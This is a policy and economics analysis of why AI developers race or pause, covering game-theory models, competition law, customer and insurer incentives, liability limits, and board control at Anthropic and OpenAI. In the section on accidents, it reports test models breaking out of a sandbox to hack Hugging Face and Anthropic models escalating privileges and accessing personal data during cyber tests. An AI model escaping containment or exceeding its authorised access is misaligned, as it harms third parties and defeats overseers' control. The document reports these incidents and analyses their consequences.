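| None | | 60% |
| There are more customers to win from a rival that pauses | 8 becomes 9 | 75% |
| A can survive a lone pause and catch up later | 2 becomes 4 | 33% |
| Each side quickly detects cheating and resumes | 2 becomes 4, and 8 becomes 6 | 20% |

Revenue growth can make a company either less or more willing to pause. It raises the reward for continuing while a rival pauses, and if that reward reached 11, the companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma. But revenue and the investment it attracts also fund reserves, which make pausing alone less damaging. Anthropic's reserves of almost $250 billion after its IPO should make it more willing than OpenAI to risk pausing alone.

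#### Verification

Verification makes cheating less profitable and limits the honest company's loss, since it can resume as soon as it catches the other. The speed of detection matters because a developer can keep a new model private for months. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to companies that see each other's progress only after a delay. In the example with gains of 40%, losses of 30% and a discount rate of 15%, their formula implies that when the risk of disaster is 6% a year, a company would break the agreement if it could hide its progress for more than about eight months. At a risk of 10%, the limit rises to more than three years, because cheating is more dangerous for the cheater too.

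This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model more information made the race riskier. But the teams in that model choose a safety level only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Companies that can respond to each other can also use that information to enforce an agreement.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes checks by outside evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them access similar to an employee's and compared them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) proposes that auditors check how companies use their chips. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. The auditors would not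 have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used it to make its models more capable would be giving the advance to its competitors.

Such a rule would also soften the financial blow, because former research chips could earn money from customers.

#### A large lead

A company that is far ahead can pause briefly whatever its rivals do. If A would still be worth 6 after pausing alone, it would pause without any assurance from B, since continuing against B is worth only 5. But B may see A's pause as its best chance to overtake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries choosing whether to race or pause, similarly distinguishes a frontrunner that can pause from a position of strength from a laggard that is tempted to cut corners.

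A lead can also discourage rivals from competing at all. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, point out that in some earlier models even a tiny advantage was enough to do this. Those models assumed that research results are predictable. AI developers have overtaken one another too often for a small lead to offer much protection.

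A leader also does not always want to use its lead to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down and lets the follower catch up only if safety research is not too far behind. If it is too far behind, the wait would be so long and so risky that the leader prefers to carry on.

#### Side payments

Payments can help when one company has more to gain from refusing a joint pause. Suppose B, which is behind, could get 11 by continuing while A paused. It would reject a joint pause worth 10 to each company. A could offer to pay B between 1 and 2 if both paused. B would receive more than 11, and A would keep more than the 8 it could get by continuing while B paused. The payment might be cash, shares, a licence to use A's models or a supply of chips.

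Trade also changes the original race between an incumbent and a challenger. Salant (1982) showed in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on companies being unable to sell their patents. In the profit example, the new product is worth $6 billion a year to the rival and $11 billion to the incumbent. The incumbent could let the rival develop it and then buy it for a price in between. The incumbent would then have less need to race, but the rival would have more reason to, because it could hope for a high price.

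### Why agreement is difficult

AI companies have so far agreed to voluntary safety commitments, but not to a common pace of development. On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

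Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and does not mention speed, so it leaves each company with the same reasons to race. Better safety work could still reduce the risk. If all three companies in Gan's model spent 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not respond to the lower danger by spending more on capability. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

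#### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to release better models later looks much like a cartel. Customers would wait longer for improvements, and the companies could keep charging for older products without fear of being overtaken. Competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts such agreements and can apply to technical development as well as prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Good intentions would probably not be a complete defence for AI developers, and even the suspicion of a cartel could lead their lawyers to forbid the conversations needed to agree on a pause.

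The law treats some kinds of cooperation more leniently. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance under which regulators weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and technical standards against the harm to competition. A shared test for dangerous abilities is therefore easier to defend than an agreed release date. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that companies coordinate on safety research. This would also be easier to defend, but it would not directly slow any company down.

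Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. Legislation could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every company, so competitors wouldn't have to agree on one among themselves. But this would not satisfy critics who, as Fudenberg and Koh report, fear that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

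#### Developers who stay outside

Every company that stays outside an agreement to pause raises the cost for the members, because it can win their customers. It can also remove much of the safety benefit by continuing to build more dangerous models. Keeping newcomers out of the market may be difficult. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites DeepSeek, which trained a competitive model much more cheaply than its American rivals, as evidence that money and hardware do not reliably protect the leading companies.

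Chinese developers are the hardest for American companies to include in a joint pause. If a Chinese company were eight months behind when the American leaders began a 12-month pause, and it kept working at the same speed, it would be four months ahead when the pause ended. But Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from through distillation (training one model on another's answers) and less advanced methods to steal. If this halved the example company's progress, it would still be two months behind at the end of the pause.

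The outcome therefore depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones, which is hard to measure because companies have reason to hide it. The example also assumes the Chinese company starts with enough chips to continue. Amodei treats coordination among democracies as a separate step from coordination with authoritarian governments, whose compliance he says would be difficult to verify.

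Models that anyone can download create another problem, because their developers cannot take them back. During a pause, other people could keep improving them, and customers could use them instead of paying for a model that had stopped improving. Gan finds the opposite effect in an ideal case where every company publishes every discovery immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, so partial openness can reduce the rewards of leading while adding competitors. It also helps foreign developers.

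#### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its precautions may slow it down relative to less constrained rivals. The warning makes it slightly easier for Anthropic to slow down, because shareholders would find it harder to claim later that they had not been told of the risk. It does not show that Anthropic has already lost business through caution, since companies list almost anything that could go wrong in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

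However, Mowshowitz notes that the filing mentions the danger to human survival only briefly, so investors learn that caution could be expensive but little about why the company might need it. The business plan also centers on recursive self-improvement, which a serious slowdown would restrict. Still, Anthropic's six-week training delay in November shows that a company with ample cash can accept a short wait even if its competitors don't, though six weeks is short enough that a developer might hope to make up the time later.

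## Customers, accidents and legal liability as reasons for caution

An AI developer that releases a model late can lose sales to competitors, but it can also lose customers by being careless. Many businesses let AI work on their own code, records and accounts, so a model's mistakes harm them directly. A bank whose AI agent leaks personal data has to compensate people and answer to regulators. It should be willing to pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, and to leave a supplier it no longer trusts.

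Revenue growth strengthens this motive because a company with larger sales has more to lose. Suppose an accident would drive away a tenth of a developer's customers for a year, and a $100 million testing programme would lower the chance of that accident by five percentage points. If the developer has $5 billion a year left after paying the costs of serving its customers, the accident would cost it $500 million. The programme would then save it $25 million on average, which is less than the programme costs. A developer with $50 billion a year left would save $250 million on average from the same programme, so the testing would be worth paying for.

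Anthropic's S-1 warns investors that a severe incident could bring legal liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Most of its customers pay by use, so they could cut their spending within days. But the filing also warns that delaying, restricting or cancelling a release for safety reasons could harm relationships with customers. Anthropic might therefore lose business from the same customers whether it has an accident or takes the precautions that would have prevented one.

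### What business customers reward

Customers have a strong interest in reliable models, which do what they ask correctly and without side effects, but much less interest in a developer postponing or giving up a more powerful model. A hospital gains if its model makes fewer errors in patients' records. It gains very little if the developer holds back a model that could help someone design a virus, because the safety benefit is spread across the whole world, while the hospital loses the use of a better product.

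A model that follows instructions faithfully is more useful and less likely to do something dangerous on its own. But customers also hand over more of their work to AI when it is reliable, which increases sales and the demand for stronger models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that Anthropic says its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. Anthropic also admits in the filing that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

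Anthropic's sales are the most obvious evidence that safety attracts business customers, but its coding agents explain the timing better. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026 in data from the payments company Ramp, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Its coding agents had become widely useful a few months earlier, whereas it had always presented itself as the cautious developer and had had a reputation for safety for years.

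Buyers' complaints were mostly about price and quality. Axios quotes Matt Rogers, head of the technology company Mill, calling the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential". Mowshowitz links Anthropic's weak third quarter to the unpopular Opus models and to problems with data retention for its Fable model. Keeping records of customers' requests can help a developer catch misuse, but some businesses don't want a supplier to keep them, so even a sensible precaution can reduce sales.

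One very large customer, the US government, openly punished Anthropic for restraint. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Any such effect did not stop Anthropic's revenue from more than doubling between the first and second quarters.

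Customers who care about safety may find it hard to switch models. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working AI system in the past year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who needed more than a month, and only 13% found the change almost effortless.

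Many of these replacements were probably upgrades from the same supplier. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, about two-thirds of the companies had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier, and only 11% had changed supplier. A customer that considers leaving after an alarming incident faces weeks of engineering, and the next supplier may have an accident of its own. The difficulty of switching therefore reduces how much business a developer loses through carelessness, and also how much it loses if caution makes a new model late.

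### How sales responded to accidents

The most serious test so far came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, then used a previously unknown method of attack to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days.

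The news broke about three weeks into the third quarter, so a strong reaction from customers should have shown up in that quarter's sales. Instead, OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half, and it gained on Anthropic. Sales stalled in the autumn, but by then GPT-6.2 had disappointed customers. We can't tell from the quarterly total whether OpenAI would have grown even faster without the attack, but a mass departure of customers is very unlikely.

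OpenAI may have faced only mild consequences because its models attacked another AI company and not the businesses that pay for them. Alspach (2026) also reports, in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". Some buyers may even have seen the attack as proof of how capable the models were.

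Investors were similarly calm about Anthropic's own incidents. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that three weeks later the company enlarged its share offering from 825 million to 980 million shares.

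Older industries offer more systematic evidence. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989) that airlines' share prices fell after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after other crashes. Passengers have good reason to avoid a careless airline. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) that polluters lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties. Investors apparently did not expect customers to leave a company for harming other people.

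Even customers who suffer directly may stay if leaving is hard. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights around the world. The company offered concessions, and a few months later it was still retaining about 97% of its subscription revenue. AI customers can reduce their use more easily than a business can replace its security software, so an AI developer might lose more business. But the loss would still depend mostly on who was hurt, and it would be smallest for accidents that mainly hurt people who aren't customers, so the law has to give developers a reason to prevent those accidents.

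### Why a company cannot pay for the largest disasters

Legal liability makes a company pay for harm it causes to others. If the company expects to pay the full amount, it has a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. If an accident has probability *p* and causes harm *H*, a company worth *W* expects to lose only *p* times the smaller of *H* and *W*.

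Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The smaller company in the table is worth $50 billion, and the larger is worth $1.5 trillion, like Anthropic at its IPO.

| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected loss to everyone | Expected loss to the $50 billion company | Expected loss to the $1.5 trillion company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
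| $100 trillion | $1,000 billion | $0.5 billion | $15 billion |

The smaller company would spend at most $0.5 billion to remove the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, although removing it would be worth $10 billion to society as a whole. The larger company would spend the full $10 billion. But even the larger company has only 1.5% of the incentive it should have to prevent a $100 trillion disaster, a loss close to a year of world economic output. Growth therefore makes companies much more careful about large accidents, but they remain far too careless about the largest ones.

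This holds for precautions with a fixed price, such as tests or security staff, but the cost of waiting grows with the company's value. At a discount rate of 15%, a six-week delay costs shareholders about 1.6% of that value, which is $0.8 billion for the smaller company and $24 billion for the larger one. Even if the delay eliminated the 1% risk, liability alone would not justify the wait for either company, for either size of disaster.

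The larger company is harder to persuade to delay when the harm is $1 trillion. It is worth 30 times as much as the smaller one, and a delay costs it 30 times as much, but its expected liability is only 20 times as high. The smaller company would wait if the chance of disaster were above 1.6%, and the larger one only if it were above 2.4%. For a $100 trillion disaster, the threshold would be 1.6% for both. If the larger company had to count everyone's losses from that disaster, a 0.024% chance would be enough to justify the delay, which costs its shareholders $24 billion, though a full calculation would also include what customers lose by waiting.

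Shareholders can lose more than the legal bill. If a $1 trillion disaster also ended the larger company's business, they would lose the whole $1.5 trillion, and the threshold for a six-week delay would return to 1.6%. But victims might collect far less than $1 trillion, because a disaster could wipe out the expected growth that makes up most of Anthropic's value. Victims would then have to share its remaining cash with lenders and suppliers.

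### What the law makes developers pay

These figures assume that a developer pays for all the harm it causes, up to the company's full value. In practice, it might pay much less. Under American negligence law, victims generally have to prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Both are hard to prove when a criminal has misused a model, or when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did. Courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, which could make up most of the damage from a cyberattack.

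Strict product liability is tougher on companies, because victims have to show only that a product was defective, not that its maker was careless. American courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but this was an early ruling in a single case. The European Union's new product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. They let individuals, but not businesses, claim for injury, damaged property and lost data. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

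Negligence has one advantage over strict liability when a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a $6 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the company would still lose everything if the disaster happened despite the precaution. The precaution therefore reduces its expected loss by only 1% of its worth, so the company will take it only if it is worth more than $600 billion. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care pays nothing, so the precaution removes the whole 2% risk of losing everything and is worthwhile for any company worth more than $300 billion. But this works only if courts can say what reasonable care is, and frontier AI has hardly any settled practice to compare a developer with.

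Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, quotes Anthropic's concern that its public statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation". A company that has described a danger in detail can hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen it. This might make the company act more carefully, or it might lead its competitors to disclose less. Chakravorti also objects that the filing covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm it could do to everyone else. For example, doctors who rely on an algorithm may lose their skills, and courts are unlikely to hold a developer liable for that loss.

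Payments that once threatened a developer can become minor as it grows. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied. That was more than its revenue for the first half of that year, but only about eight days' revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A rational company of any size would spend $1 billion to avoid a $1.5 billion payment. But as it grew, it would become much less willing to delay a product to avoid one, because each week of delay would cost it far more.

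Contracts shift some of these losses between a developer and its customers. Standard terms for AI services often limit what a customer can recover to roughly what it paid over the previous year. But *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given some customers uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses. Indemnities in this industry usually concern copyright claims, so they may give developers little added reason to prevent physical accidents or cyberattacks.

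In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the limit on liability. Courts would add punitive damages when a developer caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so the company would pay for the larger risk while it still existed and had money. Suppose its conduct carries a 0.01% chance of a $100 trillion disaster and a 50% chance of a minor accident of the same kind. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 billion, so a $20 billion penalty for the minor accident would make the company's expected penalty equal to that loss. If the chance of disaster were 1%, the penalty would have to be $2 trillion, which no frontier developer specialising in AI could pay. Courts would also need a credible estimate of the chance of disaster, and experts disagree enormously about it.

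### How insurance changes the motive

Liability insurance can make a company more careful if the insurer inspects its customers and charges careful ones less. If everyone is charged the same, companies have less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents either way.

Shavell pointed out that a company worth less than the harm it could cause also has little reason to insure fully. The $50 billion company in the example would have to pay at least $10 billion to insure against a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, while its expected loss without insurance is $0.5 billion. A government could make the company face the full cost by requiring it to buy the insurance, just as many countries require drivers and nuclear plant operators to be insured.

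Insurers don't have enough money either. The broker Aon estimated the capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, at a little over $700 billion in 2025. That would not cover the $1 trillion disaster, even if reinsurers covered nothing else. Nolan reports that Anthropic tells investors the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Its insurance did not pay all of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

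Insurers have also begun to withdraw from smaller AI risks. Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered AI accidents because they did not mention AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an optional clause that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have few past losses on which to base prices, and that AI can repeat one error thousands of times. For example, a badly set up AI inspection system on a production line can approve an entire batch of faulty goods before anyone notices.

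*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force by August, and that insurers under full state regulation offered no replacement. Most insurers still say nothing about AI in their policies, which leaves claims open to dispute (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping exclusions narrow.

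These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, and they could make those businesses more demanding customers. A manufacturer that can no longer insure against its AI's mistakes has to bear the loss itself or persuade the developer to accept it. Either way, it has more reason to ask how often a model fails and to pay for one that fails less. A developer without insurance also has more of its own money at risk in an accident it could afford. But it loses the outside inspection a good insurer would have provided, and the exclusions give it no extra reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it even with insurance.

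## Who inside a company can choose safety over profit

Customers, courts and insurers give a developer too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Its leaders can still choose to prevent them at shareholders' expense, if the law allows it and nobody else in the company can block the decision.

### What directors may and must do

Most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, are incorporated in Delaware. The board of directors hires the chief executive and can overrule or dismiss them. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors must inform themselves before they decide, and must put the company and its shareholders before their own interests. Courts rarely second-guess informed directors who have no personal conflict of interest. A board can therefore delay a model for fear of lawsuits or a ruined reputation, which would eventually hurt shareholders.

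An ordinary board can't openly sacrifice shareholders for other people. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defence that the founders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder, because the founders were protecting a community mission rather than the company's value. The limit is strictest when somebody offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company.

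Directors also have a duty to watch for serious risks, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (Meson, 2026) argues that a decision to build or deploy AI triggers this duty. Directors breach it if they fail to set up a system for reporting such risks or knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, who had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people. Such cases are hard to win and mostly concern companies that broke the law. They give boards a reason to test models and keep records, but hardly any reason to pause.

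A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Suppose delaying a model's release by a year would remove a 5% chance that it destroys the company and kills many people. At a 15% discount rate, the delay would cost shareholders 13% of the company's value, more than the 5% they would expect to lose from the risk. A board that considered only shareholders' money would therefore release the model. The board of a public benefit corporation could also consider the deaths and decide to wait.

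Shareholders can sue a public benefit board for failing to balance these interests, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's IPO price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. People a model might harm cannot sue on this ground. Investors who sue over safety decisions would struggle to win, because the law protects any balance that informed directors without a conflict of interest could sensibly have chosen. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) describes public benefit status as protecting the board from angry investors' lawsuits over such decisions, though investors can still sue.

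That protection also covers directors who decide to move faster. They can meet their duty by racing if they believe humanity is better off with a careful company in the lead.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and staff

Anthropic has five kinds of shares, which separate control of the company from a claim on its profits.

| Shares | Held by | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, staff and founders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
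| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| Class E | Staff other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees. Anthropic (2026) says they own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The founders hold a majority of that vote, so public shareholders cannot elect a director without them.

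Selling more shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1% of the votes. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' voting share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share does not expire, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave.

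The trust has less control over its fourth board seat than over the other three. 凤凰网 reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for this seat and send the decision to a staff vote, and can do the same if the trust removes the director without alleging misconduct. If this director joined the founders' three directors in voting against a pause, the trust could try to remove the director, but the committee could object and the staff could vote to keep them. The founders' side would then still have a majority of four to three. Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

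Investors once had a way to overrule the trust too. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, says a supermajority of shareholders could override the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried thought this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, because trustees who feared dismissal would not go too far. Since the IPO, outside investors cannot form even a simple majority of the general vote without the founders, so any such threat now depends mainly on the founders.

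Shareholders who think the trustees are neglecting their task have little recourse. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that shareholders can enforce the trust agreement in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. Such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars at the IPO price. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of Anthropic, but their shares have no votes and would not count. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

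### Who could order or block a pause at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could probably order a pause alone. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, he and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model. Sharma adds that, after safety tests, the company can delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use.

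If Amodei wanted to continue, a majority of the board could overrule or replace him. But in late October one of the trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. The trust's three directors together could not have outvoted Amodei unless the trust first filled its empty seat.

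Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop company decisions itself. This power seems narrow, since Anthropic says in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The clearest exception is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to proceed largely because other companies' AI already creates the same danger.

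That veto is valuable because "somebody else will do it anyway" is the argument a company in a race is most likely to use. But Anthropic can change its own policy, as it did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

Public shareholders could not vote down a pause, and the founders could not use the general vote to remove the trust's directors. But the trust's own majority could end a pause. If Amodei stopped training for a year and the company began running short of money, four directors could order him to resume, and they might sincerely believe that a bankrupt Anthropic would do humanity no good.

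Business partners have some power through their contracts. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a pause made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose financing just when it needed cash. Zinner reports that Google had $10 billion of promised financing left to provide after buying shares in November, so the amount at risk is now small compared with Anthropic's reserves. Zinner also notes that there is no evidence a supplier has used such rights to put pressure on the company.

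### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove every director (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). In an ordinary company, other shareholders could outvote an owner with 26%. OpenAI's foundation therefore has firmer control of the board than Anthropic's trust, at least on paper.

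At OpenAI, Altman normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal advisory group has assessed it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule him. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. This explicit power covers releases, so an order to stop training would probably have to come from Altman or the board.

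The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. That is stricter than the balancing Anthropic's directors must do. It also supports Altman's claim, made when he postponed the IPO, that OpenAI keeps its complicated structure so it can act against shareholders' interests. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI also has an outside enforcer that Anthropic lacks.

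But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so an appeal from one board to the other reaches mostly the same people. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote. Fried told Gioino that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023" and that Altman chose the current board himself. If OpenAI's structure makes an IPO difficult, Fried said, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the terms.

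The foundation has money at stake too. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the foundation's shares would be worth $260 billion. A delay that cut the company's value by 13% would leave the foundation with about $34 billion less to give away. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

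OpenAI's non-profit board has used its power over the chief executive once. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He soon returned as chief executive, even though the board controlled the company outright and neither investors nor staff had a vote.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, investors and employees pressured it to bring him back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to go, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Staff had a financial interest in Altman's return because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors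 who had removed him left.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not stop the staff from leaving, and an AI developer without its researchers is worth very little. Fried argues that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed and the people most concerned about safety left.

The crisis is weaker evidence about a pause than it may seem. An independent review found the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, although Gioino cites reports that safety was part of the cause. The board also explained itself badly, and the staff were defending a popular leader. If he had announced a delay and given good reasons, many of them might have supported him. A pause the founders choose is therefore much more likely to last than one a board imposes.

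Growth has probably increased the power of staff since then, because their shares are worth more and several competitors can afford to hire an entire research team. Anthropic's arrangement for a disputed director gives staff a formal way to use some of this power.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Some founders can overrule other shareholders with their own votes, without a trust or a foundation. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% at Meta. Elon Musk held almost 80% of SpaceX's votes before its IPO.

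A controlling shareholder such as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg could order a long pause and survive other shareholders' anger. But no body with a safety mission could force one to pause, and Zuckerberg has used his freedom to spend faster. The head of an AI laboratory inside such a company has much less freedom. Google DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

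Investors have mostly accepted founder control. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figures that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. The most promising companies can most easily demand founder control, so this record does not show that founder control causes better returns. But it suggests that a developer can raise money without giving investors the power to stop a pause.

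### What staff and founders stand to lose

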